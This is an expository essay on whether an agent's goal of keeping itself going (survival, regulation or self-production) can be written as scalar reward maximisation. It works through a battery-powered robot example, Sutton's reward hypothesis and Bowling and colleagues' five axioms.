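# Can an agent's goal of maintaining itself be written as reward maximisation?

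## What the reward hypothesis claims and what self-maintenance means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn by trial and error to maximise the sum of a number, called the reward, over time. The reward hypothesis is the claim that for any goal, there is some reward such that pursuing the goal is equivalent to maximising that sum. The computer scientist Richard Sutton put it forward in 2004, and much of the field has taken it for granted since. The usual examples are goals outside the agent, such as winning a game or escaping a maze. Self-maintenance is unusual because the goal concerns the agent itself. Animals that keep themselves fed and warm seem to have such a goal, and an engineer might want a machine to have one. Whether a reward can capture it depends on exactly what the hypothesis asserts and on what "self-maintenance" means,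 since the term can mean at least three different things.

### Agent, environment and return

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, from the standard textbook by Sutton and Andrew Barto, divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step the agent takes an action, and one step later it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and finds itself in a new situation.

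One example is a robot that runs on a battery with a charge between 0 and 100. Each step uses one unit, and at 0 the robot shuts down permanently. Until then, it can use each step to gather a sample or recharge. Recharging adds ten units, for a net gain of nine per step, up to the maximum of 100.

A *state* describes the situation fully enough that, given the state and the action, no other fact about the past helps to predict what comes next. This is the Markov property, and the textbook treats it as a requirement on the description rather than on the world. For the robot, the charge alone is enough. If the agent sees the state at every step, the problem is fully observed and is called a Markov decision process. If it sees only an *observation*, which may hide part of the state, the problem is partially observable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024)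 presents this second kind of problem as a relaxation of the first. Suppose the robot's gauge shows only "high" or "low". The robot can no longer tell its exact charge from the reading, but it can work it out from memory, since thirty steps of gathering after a full charge must leave seventy units.

An agent's *history* is the sequence of its observations and actions so far. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to pick the next action, either from the current state or from the history. The policy "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather" needs only the state. "Gather down to 20, then recharge to 100" needs some history, even with a perfect gauge, because at 50 the robot has to know whether it has been gathering or recharging.

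The agent maximises the *return*, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, and where chance plays a part it maximises the expected return, the average over the possible outcomes. In a task without a natural end the plain sum can be infinite. The usual remedy is a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which shrinks each reward according to its distance:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

A reward of 1 at every step for ever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9 and 100 for γ = 0.99. Though the choice of γ may hardly matter in a short game, it matters a great deal for an agent whose goal is to last. The robot runs for 100 steps on a full battery, and at γ = 0.9 a reward that comes 100 steps after the next one has about 0.00003 of the next one's weight.

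### What Sutton's claim says

Sutton's hypothesis is that any goal or purpose can be "well thought of" as maximising the expected sum, over time, of "a received scalar signal (reward)". A scalar is a single number, rather than a list with an entry for each aim. Reward in this sense is not pleasure. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, which reports a 2023 discussion between Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas, gives the example of an athlete who puts up with pain in training for the sake of a later achievement. Haas and Sutton disagreed about how pleasure and reward relate, but the hypothesis doesn't require the agent to feel anything.

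The meaning of the hypothesis depends on the vague phrase "well thought of". *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) replaces it with a condition that one can prove or refute. The paper treats a goal as a preference over histories, or over probability distributions of histories. Given any two, the preference ranks one at least as high as the other. It does not depend on the environment, which only limits the histories that can occur. In a given environment, a policy produces a distribution of histories of each length. Policy A is at least as good as policy B if, from some length onward, the goal always ranks A's distribution at least as high as B's. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that some reward function and some discount (which the paper allows to vary from step to step) rank all policies in the same order as the goal does.

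The word "onward" matters here because only the long run decides the comparison. If the robot starts with a full battery, both "always gather" and "gather down to 20, then recharge to 100" keep it alive for the first 99 steps, so a goal of staying alive gives no reason to favour either policy over that period. The goal favours the second policy because the robot is dead from step 100 under "always gather".

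The reward hypothesis is a claim about what rewards can express. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) borrow a distinction from linguistics, treating rewards as the syntax of a goal and a preference over behaviour as its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Doubling the utility of every history and adding five leaves the order of preference unchanged, so the goal is unchanged too. Asking whether a reward can capture self-maintenance is therefore rather like asking whether a language has a sentence for a certain thought. Bowling and colleagues show that such a reward exists exactly when the preference satisfies five axioms. In *Reinforcement Learning*, the slides that go with their textbook, Sutton and Barto ask whether a scalar reward is an adequate notion of a goal and reply "maybe not, but it is surprisingly flexible".

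A claim about expression is silent on where goals come from, and some well-known complaints about reward concern only that. Juechems and Summerfield, in *Where does value come from?*, describe a "reward paradox". A researcher writes the reward function for a machine, but nothing in a forest hands out points to an animal. The taste of an apple is a sensation like any other, and the animal has to work out its value for itself. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, press the question further back. One may trace an animal's rewards to its bodily needs and the needs to evolution, but evolution already presupposes creatures that persist and replicate. An agent with a reward function from an engineer, they conclude, has only borrowed norms. These are serious objections to reinforcement learning as a theory of animals or of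 agency. They leave the hypothesis untouched, however, since a borrowed reward may still rank every policy exactly as the goal does. (Hamidi and Deacon also attack the hypothesis itself, through its axioms, and that is a separate argument.)

The word "received" in the reward hypothesis is also open to interpretation. Bowling and colleagues distinguish subjective goals, whose reward the agent can compute from its own observations, from objective goals, whose reward comes from an outside designer who may see more than the agent. In a conversation with Sutton published by AIhub, Hanson gave the example of a furnace that holds a building at a set temperature. He granted that nobody rewards the furnace, but asked whether it would be maximising reward if somebody did. On the representational reading, the answer can be yes even if there is no reward signal inside the furnace. But describing something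 as a reward maximiser can leave open whether it has a goal.

People often confuse Sutton's reward hypothesis with a bolder claim. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising reward. Its example is a squirrel whose reward is the absence of hunger. To keep hunger low, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead rivals about the place, so maximising one simple reward in a rich environment requires perception, memory and social skill. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. The paper rightly distinguishes its claim from the reward hypothesis in a footnote. Either could be true without the other: every goal might have a matching reward even if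 no learning method ever became intelligent by pursuing one, and a single reward might be enough to produce intelligence even if some goals have no matching reward. The two claims support each other if one accepts John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Bowling and colleagues note that solving reinforcement learning would then be enough to build AI.

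Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) reply in *Scalar reward is not enough* that Silver and colleagues are not justified in assuming that reward is a single number. That dispute bears on both claims, but a difference between the claims matters more for self-maintenance. Silver and colleagues list survival time as one possible reward for the squirrel, alongside pain and reproductive success, and expect it to develop much the same abilities whichever it maximises. Someone who wants to write down a particular goal cannot treat these rewards as interchangeable, because two rewards may train equally clever squirrels but differ in when they make dying worthwhile.

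### Survival, regulation, self-production

In its weakest sense, "keep yourself going" means *survival*, or staying within the set of states in which you count as alive (the viable set). W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, defined this exactly in a passage reproduced in an online post titled *Cf*. He considers the set of states in which a mouse is alive, and something, C, that happens to the mouse. If the mouse always survives C, then C turns every state in the set into a state in the set, so survival is the stability of a set. The robot's viable set runs from 1 to 100. The rule "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather" always keeps the robot in this set, whereas "always gather" takes it from 1 to 0, which is outside the set.

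When chance is involved, survival becomes a matter of degree. *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018) gives as a natural measure the probability that the system's state is in the viable set at a chosen time. For the robot, this equals the probability that it has survived until then, because a dead robot cannot recover. For general use, the paper proposes low entropy instead (roughly, how little the system's state is spread over the possibilities), because a system whose state is widely spread is unlikely to be in a small viable set, wherever that set lies. But low entropy is only a necessary condition, since a robot whose battery is certain to be flat also has no spread.

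*Regulation* requires the agent to hold certain variables near preferred values, called set points, rather than merely clear of lethal limits. Physiologists speak of homeostasis, a term that *Complexity and Information* (2012) traces from Walter Cannon's account of steady states in organisms to Ashby's "essential variables", which an organism has to keep within a range. Di Paolo (2006) gives body temperature, sugar level and oxygen intake as examples. Juechems and Summerfield describe the old theory that a gap between the current and the desired state creates a drive, which behaviour serves to reduce. If the robot's set point is 60, its drive is the distance of the charge from 60. A robot that stays on the charger for ever, at a charge of 100, is perfectly safe but has a drive of 40, so survival does not imply regulation. Regulation within a band does imply survival if the whole band lies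 inside the viable set. A goal that requires only small deviations on average is looser, and could in principle be met despite a fatal deviation.

One can stipulate which variables are essential, as with the robot's charge. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) instead tries to identify them from the system's own dynamics. Without effort, the system drifts toward its end. Among other conditions, an essential variable must be able to bring the system to that end, and the system's actions must be able to affect the variable. Exposure to damage is not enough. Somebody can corrupt a language model's weights, the numbers that training has fixed, but the model neither avoids nor repairs the damage, so the weights are not essential variables by this definition. The system must have the capacity to affect the variable but need not be using it, so a sleeping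 animal still qualifies.

Both readings so far take the agent for granted. Someone else has chosen the limits and the set point, and the robot only has to keep to them. *Self-production* requires the agent to maintain the organisation that has the goal. Di Paolo's lecture hints at this difference when it distinguishes two outcomes for an organism outside its limits, disintegration and loss of identity. Suppose a technician overwrites the robot's control program with one that ignores the battery, then charges the robot by hand every day. The charge stays near 60 and the robot never goes flat, but the organisation that had the goal of keeping itself going no longer exists. Theories of self-production such as autopoiesis hold that living things meet the stronger requirement by continually making the parts and boundaries on which their own activity depends. Such a system must also regulate, because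 its processes run only under certain conditions, whereas the robot can regulate without producing any part of itself.

### Recharging for the sake of something else

All three readings concern a *final* goal, one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Many agents maintain themselves only because it serves another goal, and from a distance the two kinds look alike. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a robot that collects empty cans in an office. It gets a reward of 1 for each can, and if its battery runs down while it searches, it gets −3 and has to wait for rescue. The robot learns to go back and recharge, but it does so to collect cans. The penalty for running flat equals the reward for three cans, so if the risk is small enough and searching is productive enough, the policy with the highest return keeps searching on a low battery.

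This *instrumental* kind of self-preservation lasts only as long as it helps the agent earn more reward. For example, the battery robot might start with a full charge in a field with fifty samples, receive a reward of 1 for each, and be able to collect them all without recharging. Once it has collected them, its reward is the same whether it goes to the charger or stands still until the battery is empty.

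Regulating a variable such as temperature or acidity can be a final goal or a means to one. Hamidi and Deacon treat it as instrumental to an organism's terminal goal of self-persistence, by which they mean surviving long enough to replicate. If self-maintenance is instead read as regulation for its own sake, holding the variable steady is the final goal. The distinction matters when writing a reward, because the textbook advises that a reward should convey what one wants and never how to get it. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may take pieces and lose the game. Similarly, rewarding charge is right for a robot whose goal is its own charge but a mistake for one meant to gather samples, which may then never leave the charger.

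### The task

Four policies show how much the goals differ. In each case the robot starts at 100, the set point is 60, and a dead robot stays at 0.

| Policy | Survives? | Average distance from 60 in the long run | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gather | No, dead at step 100 | 60 | 100 in total |
| Gather down to 20, then recharge to 100 | Yes | About 20 | About 9 in every 10 steps |
| Always recharge | Yes | 40 | None |
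| Recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather | Yes | 2.5 | 9 in every 10 steps |

Under survival, the last three policies tie and "always gather" ranks below them. Under regulation, all four rank differently. A reward of 1 per sample, summed without discount, ranks a robot that gathers until it runs out of charge above one that stays on the charger forever, which contradicts every reading of self-maintenance. The table has no column for self-production because a record of charges and samples doesn't show whether the control program is still the one that had the goal.

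Writing self-maintenance as reward maximisation means finding a reward function and a discount factor under which a policy that serves the goal better always has a higher expected return, and policies that serve it equally well have equal expected returns.

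## Deciding what belongs to the agent and what to its environment

A reward function assigns numbers to the interactions between an agent and its environment, so anyone who wants to reward self-maintenance must first decide which parts of the robot are the agent. In reinforcement learning, the agent is only whatever chooses the actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* places a robot's motors, linkages and sensors in the environment, along with an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs. This definition of the agent is much narrower than the common-sense one, which includes the whole robot and treats only the field around it as the environment.

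Under the chapter's rule, anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The battery robot cannot set its charge to 80 at will. It can only plug itself in and gain nine units per step, so the charge belongs to the environment even though the battery sits inside the casing. This would be true even if the robot knew exactly how its battery behaves, because knowing how something works doesn't give full control over it. Someone may know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it.

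### The body as a nearby piece of the world

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, applies this line to a creature that has to stay alive. A "unit" consists of a body and a learning agent, and the agent interacts with the world only through the body. The body carries out the actions the agent chooses. The world then returns a stimulus and changes the body's physiological state, such as its energy and water levels, and the body sends the agent an observation. Yoshida allows that the sensors facing the outside world may be unreliable, but suggests that the unit may be able to sense its own physiological state without loss. An "alive flag" is 1 while the unit lives and 0 once it is dead.

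In this scheme, the agent that maximises reward is separate from the unit that lives or dies. The agent in the formal sense cannot die, because a policy supplies an action for every possible history, including those in which the battery is flat. A robot that follows "always gather" still issues the command "gather" at a charge of 0, but the command has no effect. The agent therefore ensures survival by maintaining an object outside itself, much as a gardener keeps a plant alive. The difference is that once the battery is empty, all the robot's actions have the same result. A model can easily include that fact, so it can still represent survival fully when the battery is treated as part of the environment.

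Lee, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents*, propose a more structured version. Interoception is an animal's monitoring of its own internal condition, and *interoceptive AI* would give artificial agents something similar. The designer splits the state into internal variables, such as body temperature, and external ones, such as the temperature of the air, and gives each group its own dynamics. The groups influence each other only through boundary variables, such as the condition of the skin. Given the boundary variables B, the internal variables I and the external variables E carry no further information about each other:

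p(I, E, B) = p(I | B) · p(E | B) · p(B)

For the robot, the internal variable I could be the battery temperature, E the air temperature and B the casing temperature. If you already know the casing temperature, you learn nothing more about the battery temperature by measuring the air temperature. The designer then makes the reward depend on the internal variables.

Internal and external variables both belong to the state, which the agent influences but does not control at will, so both fall on the environment's side of the boundary between agent and environment. Lee and colleagues contrast their proposal with conventional models that consider only external states. This contrast is a little overstated, because the textbook's can-collecting robot has its own battery level as its entire state. The split adds a way to mark part of the environment as the robot's own. The designer chooses which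 part, since internal variables in this framework need not be inside a physical body. A designer could presumably count a trading program's cash balance as internal.

Lee and colleagues concede that their scheme remains "somewhat artificial", because a designer can fix the set point, whereas in living things it emerges through learning and selection. According to *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026), strong autopoietic theorists, who tie autonomy to metabolic self-production, can accept architectures of this kind only as engineering analogues of bodily regulation, while functionalists can accept them as a specification of autonomy. This dispute hardly matters for survival and regulation, because a reward that depends on the charge ranks policies in the same order whichever side is right about the word "autonomy". It does matter for self-production, because there the goal concerns the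 organisation that does the regulating.

### The same robot with two different agents

Designers have much freedom in where they draw the line between agent and environment. The textbook observes that a driver's actions could be movements of the pedals and wheel, torques on the tyres, muscle twitches or choices of destination, and leaves as an exercise whether there is any fundamental reason to prefer one of these. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, considers learners that approximate their value functions, which give the expected return from each state. Designers can often treat a pre-processing step as part of the agent or as part of the environment, and the value functions depend on which they choose. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) uses Jiang's work to argue that the optimal policy depends on the boundary too, and adds that nearly all agents have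 many plausible boundaries.

Suppose the battery robot has a reflex in its charging circuit that plugs it in whenever the charge is 10 or below, whatever command the controller gives. If we count the reflex as part of the body, the controller can follow "always gather" and the robot will run forever, although a robot without the reflex would die at step 100 under the same policy. If we count the reflex as part of the agent, the agent's policy is "recharge at 10 or below, otherwise gather". The machine makes the same movements under both descriptions, but the agent does something to keep itself going only under the second.

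Whoever writes the reward therefore has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins before comparing policies, and may not be able to settle this permanently. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, suggests that the distinction between actions and observations can shift as an agent gains control and understanding of its surroundings. If a robot's idea of itself shifted in the same way, what it was trying to maintain would change as it learned.

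### Memory, policy and evaluator

A designer can treat the robot's motors and casing as part of the environment as easily as its battery. Each has a measurable condition that changes by its own laws and responds to what the robot does. To keep the casing sound, the designer can add the length of its longest crack to the state and reduce the reward as that crack grows.

Memory is harder to move into the environment. In the framework of Bowling and colleagues, a policy chooses each action from the entire history, so nothing in the environment can make the agent forget. To model a robot that might lose its memory, the designer has to put the memory in the environment, like a notebook, and add actions for reading and writing it. The designer must also restrict the policy to the current observation. Otherwise, losing the notebook would do little harm, because the agent would still have the history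 of everything it had read.

The policy itself is hard to place for a similar reason. If the robot's control program is the agent, the model cannot represent the technician in the earlier example of self-production, who overwrites that program. In such a model the environment supplies observations and the policy supplies actions, so the technician can change what the robot observes but not the program that determines how it responds.

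The textbook always counts the computation of reward, the process that evaluates outcomes, as external to the agent, even when it physically happens inside the robot, because reward defines the task and the agent must not be able to alter it at will. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) regards this as a shortcoming because the criteria for evaluation still come from outside, even though reinforcement learning builds evaluation into the agent's continuing interaction. This criticism is close to Hamidi and Deacon's point about borrowed norms.

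A designer can partly meet this objection by computing the reward inside the casing from the robot's charge alone. But suppose the goal includes keeping the evaluator intact, so that the set point stays at 60. The designer can add the set point to the state and subtract reward whenever it changes. That subtraction relies on a second record of the number 60, which the robot isn't tasked with maintaining. If the designer adds that record to the state as well, a third will be needed to check the second.

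### Why identical histories rank equal

These difficulties have a common formal source. Bowling and colleagues multiply two kinds of probability to get the probability of a history of length n. The environment e gives the probability of each observation o, and the policy π gives the probability of each action a:

Pr(o₁, a₁, …, oₙ, aₙ) = ∏ e(oᵢ | earlier steps) · π(aᵢ | earlier steps, oᵢ)

The goal compares policies only through these distributions, so two policies that produce the same distribution at every length must tie. They also have the same expected return under any reward function and any discount, because expected return is an average over histories. Someone who rejects the framework's account of goals could still hold that two such policies differ in worth, but no reward function could express that difference.

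The simplest illustration comes from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021). There are two states, left and right, and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent starts on the left. The only acceptable policy takes a₂ on the left and a₁ on the right, and a rival policy takes a₂ in both states. Under either policy, the agent takes a₂ on the left at every step, earns some reward r each time, and never reaches the right. Both policies therefore have a return of r/(1 − γ), whatever the rewards on the right. Bowling and colleagues call this the *steady-state* counterexample. They trace its failure to the assumption about how goals rank policies, not to any of their five axioms.

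Engineers have preferences about what an agent would do in states it never reaches. Suppose two controllers both recharge when the charge is from 50 to 55 and gather when it is higher. Below 50, one recharges and the other gathers. Starting from 100, the robot never drops below 55, so the two controllers produce the same history. An engineer would still choose the one that recharges, in case the battery develops a leak. If the model includes the leak, the charge falls below 50 in some histories. The robot dies in those histories under the second controller, so the two controllers can earn different rewards for survival.

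This answer depends on knowing the environment, which now includes the body and changes as its parts wear. Abel and colleagues prove that even if a task has a suitable reward in each of several environments, no single reward may suit them all.

Describing leaks better does not help when two controllers behave alike at every charge. Suppose the original controller follows the rule "recharge at 55 or below, otherwise gather". One night a technician replaces it with a controller that looks up the action in a table of a hundred entries, all of which agree with the rule. The gauge readings and actions are the same as they would have been without the replacement. For Bowling and colleagues the two controllers are a single policy, because a policy is just a function from what has happened so far to the probabilities of the next action. If the robot's goal was to preserve the organisation that had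 the goal, it failed that night, and no reward computed from these histories can reflect the failure.

Rewards can penalise some replacements of the robot's controller. If the new program ignored the battery and a technician charged the robot by hand, the history would contain many "gather" commands without the expected fall in the gauge, and a reward could penalise that pattern. Rewards can't distinguish the replacement from the original only when it does everything the original did. A functionalist may say that in this case the robot lost nothing worth keeping, so the objection to reward fails. For someone who holds that a self-producing system must make and remake its own parts, it matters that the technician supplied the new controller, however well it works.

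### What a designer can see

So far the histories have contained only gauge readings and actions. Under a *subjective* goal, whose reward the agent must be able to compute for itself, the reward can depend only on these, so the designer can reward a charge near 60 but not running the original program. The designer can add to the histories by giving the robot a sensor that reads its program and reports a checksum, a short number computed from the code that almost always changes when the code does. The checksum is then an observation, just as the gauge readings are.

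Under an *objective* goal, the robot needs no such sensor. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who may know every detail of the environment, and a learner, Bob, who must learn about it by interacting with it. Bowling and colleagues use this setup in a second version of their theorem, in which the preference and the reward apply to histories of the designer's observations. Alice could read the checksum and send Bob, the robot, a reward of 1 for every step on which the original program is running and the charge is above 0, without Bob ever seeing the checksum.

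The designer's history also results from a policy acting in an environment. The rule and the look-up table are still the same policy, so in the same environment they give Alice the same distribution of histories. Her checksum can differ between them only if the program's identity is a fact about the environment, which means she has already moved the code from the agent to the environment. Her reward can then rank ways of behaving by their effect on the code. For example, if technicians exchange programs at one end of the field, it can rank "gather near the workshop" below "gather at the far end". It still cannot rank the original controller above its twin as a chooser of actions.

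### Putting memory and code into the state

An obvious remedy is to add everything that matters about the agent to the state. This often works for memory. Abel and colleagues describe the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is just the agent's position. No reward that depends only on the latest step makes the four acceptable policies better than all others. If the state also records the previous direction, a reward of 1 for repeating it is enough. Similarly, one extra bit can record whether the battery robot is on its way down to 20 or back up to 100.

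Code behaves differently because it determines the action. Let the state consist of the charge x and the code c, and write c(x) for the action that the code picks at that charge. The probability of the next state is then

p(x′, c′ | x, c, c(x))

which depends on x and c alone. The state now runs forward by itself and there is no action left to choose. A reward function still gives the process a total, but there are no longer any policies to rank by it.

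The designer can restore a choice by keeping a chooser outside the state. The chooser then relies on the code in the state, and overwriting that code stops the chooser's commands from reaching the motors. Such an agent can have reasons to protect its code, and perhaps also to rewrite it. But the state contains no code for the chooser, so the reward still cannot depend on whether the chooser itself persists.

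Alternatively, the designer can treat the initial program as the only choice, ranking programs by the return each earns once it is installed and the world runs. This separates the original from its look-up-table twin, because a reward of 1 for each step on which the robot has its original code and a charge above 0 gives the twin nothing. But the maximiser is now the designer, who compares robots as a buyer might compare the durability of cars.

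A settled account of the agent might let us choose between these options, but reinforcement learning doesn't have one. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues point out that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment but none of the agent. Their list of open questions includes the boundary between the two and agents embedded in the world they act on. Hamidi and Deacon consider the reward hypothesis the closest thing to a theory of the agent in the standard formalism. That is awkward for self-maintenance, because in the textbook account the reward must be kept outside the agent.

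Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object to drawing the line between agent and environment in advance. They argue that defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments presupposes an agent with a clear boundary, and so excludes the gradual processes by which such boundaries form. The objection applies especially to self-production, where a cell has to keep making the membrane that separates it from its surroundings. A designer can treat the membrane as another variable and reward the cell for keeping it intact, but the formal line between policy and environment stays where the designer drew it, even as the cell rebuilds the membrane.

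## Checking whether the goal can be written as a reward

Once a designer has settled which parts of the robot count as the agent, they can check whether a goal can be written as a reward before trying to write one. Using the Markov Reward Theorem of Bowling and colleagues, they can test the goal against each of five axioms, which is more precise than worrying that staying alive may be too special to reduce to a number. Some self-maintaining goals satisfy all five axioms, but others don't, and the designer's options then depend on which axiom fails.

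### The five axioms

Write t for a single step (an observation and the action that follows it), h for a history, and t·h for the history that begins with t and continues with h. A preference satisfies the axioms if and only if there are a reward function r, a discount function γ with values from 0 to 1, and a utility u such that

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

The empty history has utility 0, and the preference ranks distributions over histories by expected utility. For a history of three steps, the formula gives the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). This is an ordinary return, except that the discount can differ from step to step.

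Four of the axioms come from the theory of expected utility that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. *Completeness* requires that, for every pair of distributions, either one is better or they are equally good. Indifference satisfies this axiom, but having no view does not. *Transitivity* rules out circular preferences by requiring that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

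*Independence* requires that whatever two lotteries have in common not affect the choice between them. If two coin flips both give chocolate on tails, but on heads one gives an apple and the other a banana, someone who prefers an apple to a banana should prefer the first flip. *Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain.

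Bowling and colleagues add an axiom they call *temporal γ-indifference*, which concerns what happens when the same step goes in front of two different histories. In terms of utility, it amounts to

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

The extra step multiplies the gap between A and B by γ(t). Since γ(t) lies between 0 and 1, the step can preserve, shrink or erase the gap, but cannot reverse it. The factor must also be the same for every pair of histories.

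Even without temporal γ-indifference, the other four axioms guarantee a scalar reward. They give every history a utility, so the designer can reward each step with the rise in utility it brings, u(h·t) − u(h). This reward depends on the entire history, which a real robot may be unable to store. Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence. If B is the empty history, the equation above becomes u(t·A) = u(t) + γ(t)u(A), and u(t) can serve as the reward for the step. A goal that breaks only temporal γ-indifference therefore needs more memory, while a goal that breaks independence or continuity has no utility function of this kind.

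### A survival goal that passes

Suppose the robot's goal is to maximise the probability of being alive at step 100. Survival probabilities are numbers, so they rank any two distributions, and the ranking has no cycles. Independence and continuity hold because a lottery's survival probability is the weighted average of its options' survival probabilities. For example, if A offers a 90% chance of survival, B offers 60% and C offers 20%, then a lottery with a 4/7 chance of A and a 3/7 chance of C is as good as B, since both give a 60% chance of survival.

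Temporal γ-indifference is harder to satisfy, and the goal passes only if the robot's observations include a clock. Without a clock, adding a step to the front of a history delays every later event by one step. Suppose the robot survives throughout one history, dies at step 50 in a second, and dies at step 100 in a third. Under this goal, survival is better than either death. If the same step is added to the front of each history, the earlier death moves to step 51 and is as bad as before, but the later one moves to step 101, after the deadline, and no longer matters. Survival is then still better than the earlier death but no better than the later one, so no single value of γ(t) fits both comparisons.

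With a clock, the designer can give a reward of −1 on the step when the robot dies and 0 on every other step. The discount is 1 until the robot dies or the clock reaches 100, and 0 from then on. The expected return is minus the probability of dying by step 100, so it gives the same ranking of policies as the goal. If the goal has no deadline, the same reward works without a clock. Regulation can also be written as a reward if the goal is to keep the total distance from the set point small, because that total is already a sum over steps.

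### A limit on the risk of death

Engineers usually want a robot to do something besides survive. Suppose an engineer wants a robot to gather as many samples as possible with at most a 10% risk of death. The engineer prefers any plan within that limit to any plan over it, and among plans within the limit, prefers those that gather more samples.

| Plan | Average number of samples | Risk of death | Within the limit? |
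|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 10% | Yes |
| B | 10 | 20% | No |
| C | 0 | 0% | Yes |
| Toss a coin between A and C | 2.5 | 5% | Yes |
| Toss a coin between B and C | 5 | 10% | Yes |

The robot prefers plan A to plan B because B is too dangerous. But if it tosses a fair coin, following the chosen plan on heads and plan C on tails, both lotteries are within the danger limit. The robot then prefers the lottery that includes B, which yields twice as many samples, and this reversal violates the independence axiom.

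Trying to write the reward shows the same problem. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 for each sample and −λ for dying. Plan A is then worth 5 − 0.1λ, plan B is worth 10 − 0.2λ and plan C is worth 0. Under the goal, A ranks first, C second and B last. But A is worth more than C only if λ is less than 50, and C is worth more than B only if λ is more than 50, so no value of λ produces this ranking.

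The three plans also break continuity, which requires some lottery between A and B to be exactly as good as C. Any chance of B takes the risk above 10% and makes the lottery worse than C. With no chance of B, the lottery is just plan A, which is better than C. Bowling and colleagues use a more abstract example to show both failures for constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one expected sum subject to limits on others. Adding memory would not help here, because a history records whether the robot died, but the limit applies to the probability of dying, which depends on the whole distribution of histories.

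Hamidi and Deacon base one of their two arguments against the reward hypothesis on this failure. They argue that because physiological variables have lethal limits, a drive is more like a minimum criterion to satisfy than a quantity to maximise. An animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a "survival budget" has a constrained goal, so no scalar reward can represent that goal. They add that the best policy for such a goal may have to be random. For example, if B and C are the only plans available, the robot does best by tossing a coin between them. A scalar reward can make the coin toss optimal only by making B and C equally good, in which case always following B would be optimal too.

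Hamidi and Deacon's mathematics is right, but their biological premise isn't enough to establish their conclusion. In each individual history, the animal's temperature either crosses the lethal limit or doesn't, so the goal of minimising the chance of crossing it satisfies the axioms, just as survival does. Independence fails only if the animal has a cap on that chance, below which extra safety is worth nothing, and having a lethal temperature doesn't imply such a cap. They also cite evidence that different dopamine neurons encode different prediction errors, but this concerns how brains represent value. An animal could use many signals while still trading risk against food at a steady rate.

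They concede that having several drives does not refute the hypothesis, because a fixed formula can combine the drives into one number and the state can include any weights that depend on context. This affects how to read their conclusion, which describes independence as failing in an agent whose preference ordering "shifts with context and internal state". A robot that prefers the charger when its battery is low and the field when its battery is full does not violate independence, because the battery's charge is part of the history and the reward can depend on it.

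Someone may still want to cap the risk, but Bowling and colleagues object that constrained goals violate a principle they call *sequential consistency*, under which the best way to continue from a given history should not depend on other histories that might have happened but did not. Suppose the robot has tossed its coin between B and C, and it has come up heads, so the robot now faces a 20% risk of death under plan B. That risk exceeds the limit, and A would now be better. B was acceptable before the toss because the robot had an even chance of staying safe. It is hard to see why a robot trying to keep itself going should still accept B once that chance has gone.

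The reversal is easier to defend when an operator has a hundred robots and can tolerate losing ten. If fifty robots stay on the charger, those fifty really are safe, and the operator can reasonably accept all ten losses among the other fifty. But the constrained goal is then the operator's, and it concerns the fleet.

Independence also excludes some attitudes to certainty. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues note that it rules out risk-sensitive goals, and they cite the Allais paradox, a pattern of choices that breaks the axiom. In a version about survival, an agent prefers 100 steps of life for certain to an 80% chance of 150 steps (and otherwise immediate death), but prefers a 20% chance of 150 steps to a 25% chance of 100. The second choice is the first with a 75% chance of immediate death added to both options, so independence requires the same answer. Many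 people do choose this way. Bowling and colleagues reply that behaviour can differ from the goal behind it, and that their theorem is about goals that someone can express rationally. This deals with people who would correct their choices on reflection, but someone who would still want certainty for its own sake has a goal that no scalar reward matches.

### Survival before everything else

A stricter engineer might say that no number of samples justifies any extra risk of death. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) study such goals under an axiom they call Safety First. Under this axiom, one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a plan worse than every safe plan.

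A goal that rules out any added risk of death, however small, breaks continuity. Suppose an agent prefers bringing home ten samples safely to staying on the charger, and prefers staying on the charger to death. Continuity requires that some lottery between the ten samples and death be exactly as good as the charger. No such lottery exists, because any chance of death makes it worse than the charger, and with no chance of death it is just the ten samples, which the agent prefers to the charger.

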